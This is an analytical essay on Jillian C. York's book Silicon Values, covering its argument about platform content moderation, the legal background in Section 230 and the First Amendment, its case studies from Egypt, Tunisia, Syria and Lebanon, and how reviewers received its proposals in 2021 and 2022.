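# Jillian C. York's Silicon Values: its argument, its reception and how it has aged

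## Where the book came from and what it claims

*Silicon Values*, by Jillian C. York, is about who decides what people may say online. It focuses on platforms, which are online services, such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X), where users publish to one another under the company's rules. York argues that a few US companies set those rules for billions of people, who have no say in them and little means of appeal. The subtitle, *The Future of Free Speech Under Surveillance Capitalism*, borrows the term "surveillance capitalism" from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who uses it for an economy in which companies profit by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict and influence what they do. Verso published the hardback in March 2021 and a paperback, with a new postscript, in March 2022.

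York was then director for international freedom of expression at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group that works on digital rights. She came to the subject through living in Morocco, where she learned some Arabic. She wrote about online expression in the Middle East for Global Voices, an international community of bloggers, and in about 2008 joined Harvard's Berkman Center, whose researchers were studying blogging communities in Egypt and other countries. She campaigned in Morocco in the years before the Arab uprisings and moved to EFF in 2011. In a letter also titled *Silicon Values*, her editor at Verso, Leo Hollis (2021), recalls that their first conversations about the book were on "digital colonialism", the idea that Silicon Valley companies were behaving like new empires.

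The ten chapters are "The New Gatekeepers", "Offline Repression Is Replicated Online", "Social Media Revolutionaries", "Profit over People", "Extremism Calls for Extreme Measures", "Twenty-First-Century Victorians", "The War on Sex", "From Humans to Machines", "The Virality of Hate" and "The Future is Ours to Write". The first lays out the theory that the other nine depend on.

### Content moderation and the law that permits it

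Content moderation is the making and enforcing of rules about what users may post, by people, software or both. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin explains in *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) that companies give their workers simple rules they can apply quickly to vast numbers of posts, and that the workers pass a small number of harder cases up the chain. The rules have to be simple because the posts and the people judging them come from all over the world. Software does part of the job more cheaply, particularly where it can block known material, such as images of child abuse, before anyone sees it. Users also do some of the work, unpaid, when they report posts.

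US law leaves nearly all of this to the companies, and the main statute is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. In *The New Governors* (2018), a study of how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderate content, the legal scholar Kate Klonick traces the law to two libel cases. In 1991 a court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory post on one of its forums, partly because CompuServe did not review what users wrote. In 1995 another court ruled that a rival service, Prodigy, was liable as a publisher for everything on its boards, because Prodigy deleted some posts. A company that tried to clean up its forums was therefore worse off than one that ignored them, and two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 in response.

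The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Defendants-Appellees* (2018) describes the two halves of the law. Subsection (c)(1) protects a service from liability for what its users publish, so someone libeled by another user can sue that user but not the platform. Subsection (c)(2) protects the service from suits by people whose posts it takes down. York gives the same account in her first chapter and, quoting the Australian scholar Nic Suzor, describes the result as a right to remove content without any responsibility to do so.

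That right also comes from the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech against the government, though public argument often treats Section 230 as its only source. US courts have long held that the amendment lets a private publisher choose what to carry. EFF's lawyers cite a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court refused to make a newspaper print material it did not want, even though the justices did not dispute that a few owners had come to control the press. York (2021) takes the same view of the law in *Who Should Decide?*, an essay written days after Twitter and Facebook suspended President Trump. She says that repealing Section 230 would not stop companies from removing what they dislike, because the First Amendment would still protect them. Repeal would expose them to more lawsuits over what they leave up, so they would probably remove more, and smaller competitors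 would find the risk harder to bear.

### The argument of the first chapter

York opens *Silicon Values* by asking readers to imagine a society whose laws are made behind closed doors, without a vote, and can change at any time. "Minimally trained workers in faraway locales" and, increasingly, machines enforce them. People affected by a mistake can rarely get it corrected. York writes that this society already exists inside the platforms. In 2020 Facebook alone had more than 1.7 billion daily users, about 300 million more than the population of China.

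She then asks how the internet got there when early advocates such as John Perry Barlow, who co-founded EFF in 1990, had promised the reverse. In February 1996, on the day President Clinton signed the act that contained Section 230, Barlow wrote "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", telling the world's governments that they had no authority online. He hoped that users would govern themselves by something like the Golden Rule. York admires the text, but she thinks Barlow foresaw only that states would try to control the internet, and not what the next generation of founders would build there "through unbridled neoliberal capitalism".

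York bases her account of the early web's freedom partly on her own memories, which are a little unreliable. She recalls meeting no speech restrictions until well into the 2000s, yet she first went online through Prodigy, the company whose deletions led to the 1995 ruling. Moderation existed from the start, but the number of people subject to a single company's rules grew.

York defines censorship as an authority asserting its values over the public by restricting expression it objects to. She insists that the term is "value-neutral", so it covers bans that most people approve of, such as those on images of child sexual abuse, and the ban on Holocaust denial, which a majority of Germans support. The authority doesn't have to be a government. Churches and monarchs censored before nation-states did, and in York's account companies now censor alongside states.

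Klonick, by contrast, writes "moderate" and "curate" and avoids "censor", because to her the word suggests only removal, along with a kind of cultural discipline. That is fair, since platforms also decide what to leave up. York's usage usefully blocks the easy reply that only governments can censor. But if every removal is censorship and some censorship is good, then showing that Facebook censors proves nothing against Facebook, and York needs a further test to tell bad censorship from good.

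In this chapter she judges speech rules mostly by procedure, as her comparison with Germany shows. German law forbids much speech that US law allows, but an elected parliament wrote the statutes, and they are public, so someone who breaks them does so knowingly and can expect the consequences. A platform's user has none of these assurances. Unelected executives "with no particular qualifications" write the rules and can change them at a whim, and the company may remove a person for any reason or for none.

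York borrows Klonick's phrase, the "New Governors", to describe this kind of power. The older picture of free speech had two parties, a government and a speaker. Klonick adds the platform as a third party between them and credits the idea to Balkin, who draws it as a triangle with states, the companies that run the internet's infrastructure, and speakers at its corners. States still punish speakers directly, but they also pressure the companies to do it for them. For example, Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required social media companies to take down many kinds of illegal speech within 24 hours of a complaint. A company will remove too much if it faces a penalty for leaving a post up and almost no penalty for taking it down. Balkin and other lawyers call this collateral censorship.

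York adopts Klonick's framework for describing the new governors, but her judgement of them is much closer to Balkin's. She quotes Klonick's description of the companies as motivated "to reflect the democratic culture and free speech expectations of their users". Klonick based that view on internal documents and interviews with people who had designed the moderation systems. She found the companies more principled than their critics supposed, though she also saw a serious threat in their lack of direct accountability. Balkin compares them to a nineteenth-century autocratic state that respects basic freedoms but bends its rules for the powerful and gives ordinary subjects no hearing.

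Balkin also explains the link to surveillance capitalism, which the first chapter leaves largely implicit. On his account, a platform's rules and its data collection both come from its business model, which is selling users' attention to advertisers. The platform has to govern users to keep the site absorbing and reasonably safe, so that they keep paying attention. It also has to watch them, because it needs to know who is looking to sell that attention at a good price.

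### Three sets of values

York explained the title to Ethan Zuckerman, a co-founder of Global Voices, on the podcast Reimagining the Internet, in the episode *Jillian C. Yorke Thinks Fighting Censorship Needs Platform Accounability*. She sees three competing sets of values. US values about speech rest on the First Amendment. Universal values are those of international human rights, to which much of the world subscribes. "Silicon values" are "the very particular ideologies of a select few really privileged individuals", meaning the people who run the large platforms, above all Mark Zuckerberg and the executives around him at Facebook.

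When asked what those ideologies contain, York said, for example, that Facebook's leaders rank political expression above every other kind and do not weigh harm when they decide what to allow. She described them as prudish about bodies and conservative about gender, which they attribute to the sensitivities of a "global community". She added that Zuckerberg believes a person with more than one identity lacks integrity, which is why Facebook insisted on real names. York suggested that if Germans had built Facebook, it would tolerate far more nudity and much less violence.

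Silicon values clearly differ from American law, since the First Amendment protects non-obscene nudity and most hate speech, and the platforms forbid both. They are harder to separate from American culture. Klonick found that the platforms started from American free-speech norms, and York herself told Zuckerman, in the same conversation, that the companies "entrench US ideologies" and export them, which she called colonialism. The three-way scheme works best as a claim about authority, namely that Facebook's rules are what a small group of executives preferred rather than what US law or human rights treaties require.

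This thesis is narrower than the one on the back cover. The publisher's description, which also appears on York's web page for *Silicon Values*, says that corporations and platforms now control people's access to information "to a greater extent than any state". York makes no such ranking in the first chapter. She writes that today's gatekeepers are "not only nation-states" but also global companies, and she notes that the companies lack the heavy weaponry of states. The stronger claim would be hard to reconcile with her own examples, which include governments that imprison people for insulting a ruler. Facebook's rules reach more people than the laws of any one country, but the worst Facebook can do to a user is ban them. In the preface, which Global Voices quoted in *LIVE on February 10* (2021), York describes her subject as "a system apart" that governs how people express themselves online,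 which is closer to what she sets out to show.

### The objection from private property

York reports that critics of her earlier work repeatedly argued that Facebook is private property, that its users agreed to its terms, and that a company owes nobody a place to speak. She accepts most of this. She writes that Facebook and Twitter are "legally speaking, akin to the shopping mall", and she does not object to a Jewish dating site excluding Christians or a knitting forum banning politics.

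She has two replies. The first is that a few all-purpose platforms have become the agora, or public meeting place, for billions of people, so a rule that is harmless on a knitting forum matters a great deal there. The second is that the founders told early users these were places for the free exchange of ideas, people built their public lives on them in that belief, and the restrictions multiplied afterwards.

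York cites the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) as legal support. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its houses, streets, sewers and shops, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. A Jehovah's Witness was handing out religious literature on the pavement near the post office. The company had posted notices forbidding this without written permission and told her she would not get any. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Black wrote that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion" and that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the rights of the people who use it limit his own. He reasoned that Chickasaw worked like any other town and that its residents had the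 same need for open channels of communication, whoever owned it.

This would suit York's argument, since hardly any owner has opened its property to the public more widely than Facebook. The Court extended *Marsh* to a shopping mall in 1968, but it narrowed that ruling in 1972 and overruled it in 1976, holding that a business does not take on a public function merely by opening to the public. York's comparison with the mall therefore works against her under the federal Constitution, although Klonick notes that California's courts have given speakers in malls more protection under state law.

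According to a 2022 review titled *Silicon Values* on Pixel Envy, a Canadian writer's blog, York states on page 14 that no court had yet extended *Marsh* to the internet's "quasi-public spaces". The reviewer found a case in which someone had tried to extend it. York's sentence is accurate but favors her side, because judges had considered the idea and rejected it. Klonick cites a federal court that rejected it as early as 1996, in a dispute over AOL's email service.

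The case the reviewer found is *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020). Prager University is a non-profit that makes short conservative videos, not a university. YouTube had tagged several dozen of its videos as unsuitable for Restricted Mode, a filter that schools, libraries and some individuals switch on. Between 1.5 and 2 per cent of users had it on. YouTube had also barred advertising on some of the videos. Prager sued, arguing that YouTube had become a public forum and so had to obey the First Amendment. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against it.

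Under Judge McKeown's reasoning, York's replies about size and about promises both fail as legal arguments. A private company counts as an arm of the state only if it performs a function that has been both traditionally and exclusively the government's. Running elections or a company town qualifies, but "not much else" does. Hosting other people's speech does not, since comedy clubs and even grocery stores do that. Chickasaw's owner had supplied the full range of municipal services, whereas YouTube runs a video site, however popular. Prager had also pointed to YouTube's public commitment to free expression and to an executive's statement to Congress that the site was a neutral forum. McKeown answered that a private company cannot turn itself into a public forum by saying so. She dismissed a separate false advertising claim partly because such statements were too vague to mislead anyone in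 the legal sense.

EFF, York's employer, had asked for this result. Its lawyers called YouTube's treatment of the videos "faulty on many accounts" but constitutional. They warned that if Prager won, platforms would be bound by the First Amendment and could not remove lawful nudity, harmless falsehoods or most abuse, and a site set up for one community could not exclude views its members found abhorrent. The lawyers wanted the large companies to adopt human-rights standards voluntarily. Balkin rejects the company-town analogy on similar grounds. He adds that, in practice, a town can fine people who misbehave, but a platform can only delete their posts or ban them, which are the penalties that First Amendment doctrine makes hardest to impose.

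York does not ask for that remedy either. In *Who Should Decide?* she writes that there is no requirement that platforms be neutral, "nor should there be". *Marsh* is more useful to her as a historical example than as a legal precedent, because it shows that Americans once decided that private ownership of a town did not settle what could be said there. McKeown left room for such an argument when she remarked that fears about the power of big technology companies had a place in policy debates but not in her application of the First Amendment.

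The most important point in that debate is probably one York makes in the essay. She writes that Facebook is within its rights to ban Trump, or photographs of breastfeeding mothers. The problem is that its users "have virtually nowhere else to go", which she blames on the company's acquisitions and unchecked growth. This claim about markets is stronger in some places than in others. An American banned from YouTube has other outlets. EFF's lawyers point to countries where the big platforms are the only effective way to reach the public outside the government's control, and a user there who loses an account may lose their audience altogether.

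## The cases the book argues from, 2007 to 2020

Chapters 2 to 9 of *Silicon Values* consist largely of cases, many of them from the Middle East and North Africa. York knew some of the people involved and took part in some of the events.

### Egypt

Wael Abbas, an Egyptian journalist, began documenting protests and police violence in 2006 and put the videos on YouTube. One showed two officers sodomizing a bus driver and helped convict them, a rare outcome in Egypt. In November 2007 YouTube closed his account. Abbas told Sandels, in *YouTube terminates account of blogger*, that the company's email mentioned inappropriate content and complaints from users. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), YouTube removed 181 videos, including some about street protests and voting irregularities. YouTube would not explain the removal until the US press covered the story. It then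 said it had removed the videos "because the context was not apparent", and it restored them.

YouTube's rules forbade graphic violence, users complained about it, and whoever handled the complaints did not know what the videos were for. That was enough to produce this result without YouTube siding with the Egyptian police. It also fits York's description of enforcers who are unaware of local conditions.

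Ten years later, two more companies suspended Abbas. EFF (2018) reports that Facebook suspended him for 30 days in November 2017 over a post accusing a named person of running a scam. EFF contacted Facebook, which reversed the suspension. In December, Twitter suspended his account, which had 350,000 followers, without warning. It did not answer EFF's query. Egyptian state security arrested him in 2018.

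York presents this as a case of deplatforming, the removal of a person or group from a platform. She told the New Statesman that the practice affected the left long before it affected the right. In *Silicon Values* she writes that Egypt's government "finally got its way" with the cooperation of two of the biggest platforms. The evidence doesn't establish that they cooperated. Al-Ahram, an official newspaper, reported the ban approvingly, and the government clearly benefited. But Facebook had let Abbas back on, and Twitter gave no reason, so nobody outside the company could tell whether Egypt had asked for anything. The evidence better supports the complaint that Twitter could take down a large archive of the revolution without telling its owner why.

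York's other main Egyptian case is "We Are All Khaled Said", a Facebook page named after a 28-year-old whom two police officers beat to death in Alexandria in June 2010. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive, created the page and ran it under a pseudonym. Global Voices' *Egypt* (2010) reported that Facebook disabled the page on the evening of 25 November 2010, when it had more than 300,000 followers and was inviting them to a protest the next day. Parliamentary elections were approaching. Facebook said Ghonim had broken its real-name rule.

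Emails that Newsweek obtained and The Daily Beast published in 2011 show how Facebook came to restore the page. Staff at two US-based NGOs, Freedom House and the Committee to Protect Journalists, wrote to Richard Allan, Facebook's policy director for Europe. Two months earlier, at a conference in Budapest, Allan had told activists that they could bring human-rights concerns to him. York and Zuckerman also pressed the company. Allan replied that there was "no discretion here", because fake accounts threatened the integrity of the whole system, but that Facebook would restore the page if a real person administered it. Nadine Wahab, an Egyptian émigré in Washington, agreed to do so and gave Ghonim her password, so he ran the page through an account in her real name.

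It is less clear who wanted the page gone. Facebook said that no government had contacted it. Ahmed Saleh, another administrator, said in a Boston Review interview that Egyptian state security had flooded Facebook with complaints, which caused its software to close the page. Both statements could be true, since state agents can file complaints without identifying themselves. *Social Media and the Activist Toolkit*, a 2012 journal article by York and the communication scholar William Youmans, describes similar tactics elsewhere. Members of an Arabic-language Facebook group reported known atheists for breaking the identification rule. In Sudan, government agents posted pornography on protest pages and then reported the pages. These cases fit the title of York's second chapter, "Offline Repression Is Replicated Online", fairly literally, and the tactics can work without the company agreeing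 with the repression.

The strongest evidence that personal contacts mattered comes from Tunisia. A man who called himself Ali ran SBZ News, the main Facebook page for news of the revolution there, and like Ghonim he used a pseudonym. He told Newsweek that Facebook took the page down five times as its following grew. He had no NGO connections, so he wrote to the general appeals address, and three weeks later Facebook asked him for a scan of his passport. Ali and Ghonim had broken the same rule for the same reason, within a few months of each other, but Ghonim's side knew whom to email. Together the two cases support York's claim about weak appeals much better than the Egyptian case would alone.

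One of the bloggers in Global Voices' *Egypt* (2007) argued that YouTube was the wrong tool and that Abbas should use an activist site such as Indymedia. York told Newsweek in 2011 that she would recommend activists find an alternative to Facebook. By 2021 she was less hopeful about alternatives, at least for Syrians. On Reimagining the Internet she pointed out that people in a war zone can't easily build their own site, that YouTube is already on their phones, and that Vimeo and Dailymotion treat such videos no better. Youmans and York had also noted that a platform built for activists may lack the casual sympathisers whom activists need to reach.

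### Profit, governments and staff

Facebook's real-name rule also had commercial value. Youmans and York quote Eric Schmidt of Google, which had a similar policy, as saying that the company could bill people if it had their real names. Real identities also produce better data about consumers. Facebook's designers gave another reason, that anonymity makes abuse easier, and they had some grounds for it. In 2011 a supposed lesbian blogger in Damascus, whom journalists had used as a source on the Syrian protests, turned out to be an American man living in Scotland.

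Governments gain influence over the companies through the same commercial interests. A company can refuse a demand that has no legal force in its home country, but the government can then block its site, cutting it off from a market. Refusing is harder still if the company has employees and money in that government's country. Youmans and York give two examples from China. Google launched a censored search engine there in 2006, shortly after opening an office. Yahoo gave information about the journalist Shi Tao's account to Chinese state security. Prosecutors used it to convict him of leaking state secrets, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison. When Youmans and York were writing, Google and Twitter were the only social networking companies that published the government requests they received, so outsiders couldn't know how often the others complied.

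In her fourth chapter, "Profit over People", York writes that the companies increasingly hire policy staff from government, law enforcement and each other's policy teams, so that "only a certain subset of people" can enter (p. 92). She argues that Silicon Valley's policymaking has therefore come to resemble a government's and, because it lacks any democratic participation, an authoritarian government's.

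Allan is an awkward example for York. He was a member of the House of Lords and a former MP who had come to Facebook from the technology company Cisco, which is the background she describes. But he also found a way to restore Ghonim's page, and on 25 January 2011, the first day of the Egyptian uprising, he told its administrators that Facebook had put the key pages under special protection. The backgrounds of policy staff help explain whose worries they will find familiar, but don't predict their decisions very well. York's comparison with authoritarian government is better supported by the fact that nobody outside the company had any say in who held Allan's job.

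### Syria and Lebanon

Government pressure is easiest to see in York's account of extremism, because YouTube had at first moved towards leaving violent footage up. In May 2011 YouTube took down a video of the battered body of Hamza Ali al-Khateeb, a boy whom the Syrian authorities had reportedly tortured and killed. It restored the video after a journalist at The Nation alerted its staff. That month Olivia Ma, YouTube's manager of news, said that the rules made an exception for educational, documentary or scientific videos and that the company would "adjust our policies in real time". Zuckerman recalls that YouTube, without any request that he knew of, kept up footage of police in Bahrain firing live ammunition at protesters, with a notice explaining its historical importance.

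York says that YouTube allowed even beheading videos in this period, because its staff understood the value of documentation. As the Islamic State grew, the US government, followed by other governments and the public, pressed the companies to do more about terrorism, and they "did a 180". They began to remove footage that Syrians had posted as a record of the war, increasingly with software. The removals were a loss to courts as well as historians. York notes that war crimes tribunals have used evidence from platforms, particularly material collected by the Syrian Archive, a project of Mnemonic.

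Youmans and York documented the permissive phase while it was happening, so the account of it doesn't depend on memory. That phase also shows that a company could treat the same kind of footage differently, which few of York's other cases show.

York's case from Lebanon concerns Hezbollah, a political party with an armed wing. The US lists the whole group as a foreign terrorist organisation, while some other countries list only the armed wing. York believes that the platforms have always followed the US list without admitting it, though Twitter was an exception for some years, and she says that US law may not require them to follow it. She says the other companies removed Hezbollah's own posts, which she finds somewhat reasonable, but also most discussion of the group, so people in Lebanon could not freely discuss one of their main parties. Rival parties that had also engaged in violence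 were not listed, so in her view US companies were in effect "picking and choosing winners".

York gives no count to support "most", but the mechanism is plausible. It also complicates her title, because the values that Lebanese users encountered in this case were largely those of US foreign policy. Executives chose to apply the list broadly, but the list came from Washington.

### Nudity and sex work

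York's two chapters on sex contain the clearest examples of what she calls silicon values, because no government had required the rule they focus on. Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram forbid images of female nipples but allow male ones. York says this affects breastfeeding mothers, people who have had mastectomies, trans and non-binary people, and artists, among others. She also argues that the platforms' rules on sex stop sex workers from finding one another and sharing information that would keep them safer.

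Courtney Demone, a trans woman, tested the rule by documenting her transition on Instagram. Her body changed gradually, but the rule has only two categories, so at some point the company had to decide that she had become a woman. York argues from this example that the company, by enforcing the rule, imposes a theory of gender it never had to defend.

When York asked companies for their reasons, she had trouble getting a straight answer. One employee, who was about to leave, told her casually that without the ban people's feeds would be full of nipples. York replied that male nipples already filled hers, and asked why users couldn't switch a filter on or off. The argument for a filter is better than the one from Demone's transition, because that is a hard case, and nearly every rule has some. Software would still have to sort the pictures and would make mistakes, but anyone who wanted to see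 a wrongly sorted picture still could.

York says that people on the left, as well as conservatives, have told her this subject is unimportant compared with torture and war. She disagrees that political expression deserves more protection than cultural expression. Readers can disagree with her on this and still accept the evidence, which shows executives imposing their own preference on a very large number of people.

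### Automated moderation

Automated moderation uses software, including machine learning, to find, remove or demote posts. York explains its limits with the example of a ball and a square, and cites Dave Willner, who helped design Facebook's early rules. Software can sort balls from squares because the difference is visible and each object belongs to one category. Facebook treats nipples as if they could be sorted in the same way.

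The simplest kind of automated moderation matches files without interpreting them. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each new upload and compares it with the hashes of files the company has already banned. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, points out that a topless photograph posted as protest differs from one posted as pornography only in the user's intent, which the picture does not show. Likewise, a militant may post footage of an execution as propaganda and an archivist may post it as evidence, but if the files are identical, so are their hashes. Matching can also miss banned material. After a terrorist livestreamed a mosque shooting in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook added the video's hash to its database, but for days trolls got past it with slightly altered copies.

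Software that counts users' actions also has difficulty detecting their purpose. In mid-2010 Facebook disabled the account of a Tunisian activist, Rafik Dammak, and told him the decision was "absolutely final". He suspected that supporters of the regime had reported him. A Facebook official said that people had rejected too many of his friend requests and that he had ignored warnings about spam. If so, the system worked as designed, but an activist trying to reach as many strangers as possible behaves much like a spammer.

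York concludes from such failures that algorithms are "simply incapable of encapsulating the human experience" (p. 182), and she warns that no one can tell what cultural norms they will spread once companies remove people from the process. She took a milder view in an earlier chapter for the collection *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms*, where she wrote that human and algorithmic moderation both have problems, that the two would probably have to work together, and that expert oversight could improve both.

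The earlier version is easier to defend. An image alone doesn't show why someone posted it, whether software or a hurried person reviews it, and YouTube was already failing to recognise context in 2007, when it acted on users' complaints about Abbas. York's examples support a claim about how little information the systems of the 2010s used, but the sentence on page 182 is about algorithms in general, so later systems can be evidence against it.

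### Hate speech that stayed up

Companies mostly removed too much in the earlier cases, but in Myanmar Facebook left up hate speech that contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. On page 19 York contrasts Facebook's inaction there with the platforms' eager compliance in France and Germany. Those countries had laws that required companies to remove hate speech, and Myanmar did not, so the comparison can't show that the companies' attitude alone explains the difference. It does fit her argument about profit, since companies risked legal penalties if they ignored France or Germany.

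York doubts that anyone could moderate a platform with billions of users well, but she also says that Facebook has not really tried. In her view, it hires an Ivy League graduate of the right ethnic background for a region and calls that diversity. She adds that, as she understands it, regional staff lack resources and control over decisions, though she did not hear this from the staff member she names.

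York's evidence from Facebook's moderators in Dublin is more direct. During Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, platforms largely tolerated his anti-Muslim rhetoric because they were reluctant to remove politicians' speech. York reports that in 2015 the Dublin team tried, without success, to explain to colleagues the global effect of making "exceptions for the sake of US politics" while removing political content from other countries. If her account is right, ignorance cannot fully explain the policy, because people inside the company had described the problem. The episode also supports her point about who decides, since the employees who objected were outside the United States and were overruled.

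York goes further on page 201, where she describes Silicon Valley's leadership as "rife with white supremacist sympathizers". The Dublin episode doesn't show that, because executives who feared a fight with a presidential candidate, or who cared most about their own country's politics, would have made the same decision.

### How much the cases can prove

In 2012, Youmans and York chose cases in which a major platform was involved, the documentation was credible, and "interference with activist purposes was apparent". They were careful to say that they were not seeking generalisations. Their selection criteria make sense for finding out how a rule harms activists, but they can't produce an error rate, because they exclude decisions that harmed nobody. In *Silicon Values*, York makes broader claims from much the same kind of material, including two of the same Egyptian cases.

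Other people's estimates do not establish how common mistaken moderation was. Mohamed Okda, an Egyptian political consultant, told Middle East Eye that he believed bans might have affected thousands of activists, but this was an impression. EFF calls Abbas's experience "the tip of the iceberg". That is probably right, because people without contacts, like Ali, are the least likely to come to an advocate's attention. But it does not show how many such cases there were, or how that number compares with the number of posts that moderators judged correctly.

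Interviews with insiders have a different weakness, which is that each gives only one person's explanation. Colleagues who wrote the rule on nipples might have explained it differently from the departing employee who remarked on it casually. Still, interviews are often the only way to learn why a company did something, and the Dublin objection would probably have stayed unknown without them.

It's also hard to tell from a bad outcome whether another rule would have done better. An Egyptian activist suggested to Youmans and York that platforms should allow anonymous accounts and mark them with a symbol. This would have protected Ghonim, but it might also have helped the people who, according to Saleh, used automated accounts to swamp the Khaled Said page with attacks during the uprising. Choosing between the rules would require knowing how many dissidents and impostors each would affect. York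 has better evidence for warning pages on graphic videos, since YouTube had used them, and she wrote in a 2011 blog post that she didn't mind them.

Legal scholars have since argued about whether single cases are the right way to think about content moderation. They were not discussing York's book, but the dispute bears on it. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek 2022) objects to treating moderators like judges who apply rules to one post after another. Douek argues that regulators who accept this picture demand more notices and appeals for individual users, which produces "accountability theatre". Regulators should instead examine the decisions companies make before any particular post appears, Douek argues, such as how they design their systems. A review in Jotwell summarises the proposal as learning from administrative law instead of from courts.

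Klonick replied that this picture is a straw man. Scholars had described moderation as a system for years, she wrote, and Douek had built the "standard picture" from eight works without explaining why she chose them. Even if scholars had focused too much on individual decisions, those decisions would still be part of the system, and anyone studying it would need to describe them accurately. Klonick agreed that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little.

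Klonick's defence fits York's method reasonably well, because York worked out the rules by following single removals. Douek's criticism applies more to the remedy the Egyptian cases seem to call for. Better appeals would have helped Ali, and perhaps Abbas, although Youmans and York observed that a restored video may come back after its viewers have gone and its moment has passed. Better appeals would have done little for Lebanese users discussing Hezbollah, or for a woman posting a topless photograph, because a reviewer applying the company's rules perfectly would have upheld the removal.

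## York's proposals and the reviews of 2021 and 2022

In the last chapter of *Silicon Values*, York says she used to believe that platforms should leave nearly all speech alone, a belief she now calls "naïve" (p. 228). Karlin Lillington, who reviewed the book for the Irish Times, had heard York defend this view at conferences, where she argued that the best way to counter hateful speech was to let people examine it publicly. York writes that she would still think so "were it not for the platforms".

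Her reason is freedom of reach, the power to spread one's speech to a large audience, as distinct from the freedom to speak at all. Laurie Clarke, who interviewed York for the New Statesman, describes the worry as hatred and incitement reaching millions of screens within seconds. Under the old view, critics could answer a hateful claim in front of the people who had heard it. That is plausible for a pamphlet or a public meeting, but much less so for a post that reaches millions of people before anyone replies, since many of them will never see the reply.

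If reach is the problem, a platform could leave a post up and stop promoting it. The activists and artists in York's cases needed reach too, so this could still harm them, even if it sounds milder than deletion. Zuckerman said on Reimagining the Internet that someone whose work breaks Facebook's rules can still express it, but perhaps not to an audience large enough to have a cultural impact. Limits on reach may also be harder to contest. York wrote in 2019 that companies had introduced subtler kinds of enforcement, some of which users could not appeal.

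She came closest to applying the idea in July 2021, when protesters from the Real Facebook Oversight Board, which has no connection with Facebook, laid body bags outside the company's Washington office. They wanted Facebook to ban "superspreaders", the few accounts they blamed for most disinformation about Covid-19 vaccines. In *Disentangling Disinformation*, York (2021) agreed that Facebook could do better with these accounts, which are easy to find because they post so much. But she opposed letting any authority decide what is true across the whole platform. Her example was ME/CFS, a chronic illness that some doctors still do not take seriously. If Facebook followed those doctors, it would silence patients who use the site to find one another. York's new position therefore seems to allow firmer action against a few very prominent accounts but not a general duty to remove falsehoods, which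 is a smaller retreat from her old view than the word "naïve" suggests.

### An audit, inclusion and a movement of users

An unnamed reviewer on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing website, describes the last chapter's proposals in some detail. York first calls for an independent and comprehensive audit of content moderation, which would recommend new rules and processes. She wants the companies to include more people and perspectives from outside white America when they design their products. She also argues that neither corporations nor governments will repair the damage, so people will have to "listen and learn from one another" and build solutions together (pp. 226–7).

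The audit is the most specific of these proposals. York's Guardian article of February 2021, *It's taken Donald Trump to show social media giants the meaning of moderation*, lists some questions for it. Do platforms still need to ban nudity, or to require "authentic names"? How can they apply their rules on incitement equally to ordinary citizens and world leaders? In the article she asks the companies to conduct the audit themselves, whereas in the book she calls for an independent one. The difference matters because a company reviewing its own policies might well drop the nudity rule, but is unlikely to conclude that it has too much power. York wants civil society to settle the answers, "however that could be achieved". That leaves open who would appoint the auditors, what internal records they would see, and whether a company would have to act on their findings. Unless a legislature compelled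 the companies to cooperate, they could refuse.

Inclusion also depends on the companies. York told Zuckerman that "very real inclusion" means hiring people who grew up, lived and worked in a country, and who differ in education and gender as well as ethnicity. In the Guardian she adds that the companies should diversify their executives as well as their staff, and pay all their workers adequately. Companies could start doing this immediately, but York names no targets, and her own evidence suggests that hiring isn't enough. Facebook already employed the Dublin moderators who objected to its exceptions for American politics, and their colleagues overruled them. The proposal would have to cover who makes the decisions, so the point about executives is probably its most important part.

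The movement of users is the vaguest of York's proposals. The publisher's description on York's web page refers to "a user-powered movement against the platforms" and a new form of ownership over personal data. A reviewer at WhatsYourTech.ca, a Canadian technology site, repeats the idea and connects it with schemes such as Tim Berners-Lee's "pods", in which people would store their own data. Neither quotes York on data ownership. The passages that reviewers do quote from the chapter are closer to an appeal than a plan. They name no organisation, no first demand, and no way to put pressure on a company whose users, as York says elsewhere, have almost nowhere else to go.

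### The book and the Trump ban

York finished the book before its most obvious test case. On 7 January 2021, the day after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Twitter and Facebook suspended his accounts, and on 8 January Twitter made its ban permanent. In CJR's *Platform ban of Trump and Parler raises questions about speech and power* (2021), the journalist Mathew Ingram describes how the bans spread to YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and several payment services. Amazon also stopped hosting Parler, a Twitter-like site popular with the right. Defenders of free speech disagreed about these decisions. Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute thought platforms could justifiably suspend a leader who used his account to incite violence. Kate Ruane of the American Civil Liberties Union said everyone should worry when companies hold unchecked power over platforms that billions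 depend on.

Verso already had *Silicon Values* and presented it as a contribution to the dispute. York's editor, Hollis, opened his letter of 25 January by asking whether Zuckerberg and Twitter's Jack Dorsey had been right, and he reported that journalists were seeking York out.

York wrote in the Guardian that the ban on Trump pleased her and that she slept a little better the first night, but that within weeks all her old concerns had returned. She suspected that the companies had waited until his last days in office because acting then had no downside for them and looked good. She had no inside evidence for this, and she granted that the threat of further violence could explain the timing.

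She objected more firmly to the special treatment Trump had enjoyed before the ban. Facebook and Twitter had protected elected officials' posts more than anyone else's. In 2019 York had seen "some sense" in this, since people should know what their politicians are saying. But in *Who Should Decide?* she gave more weight to the evidence that hateful speech does more damage when it comes from a public figure. Her argument about reach also supports this objection, because a president reaches far more people than almost anyone else.

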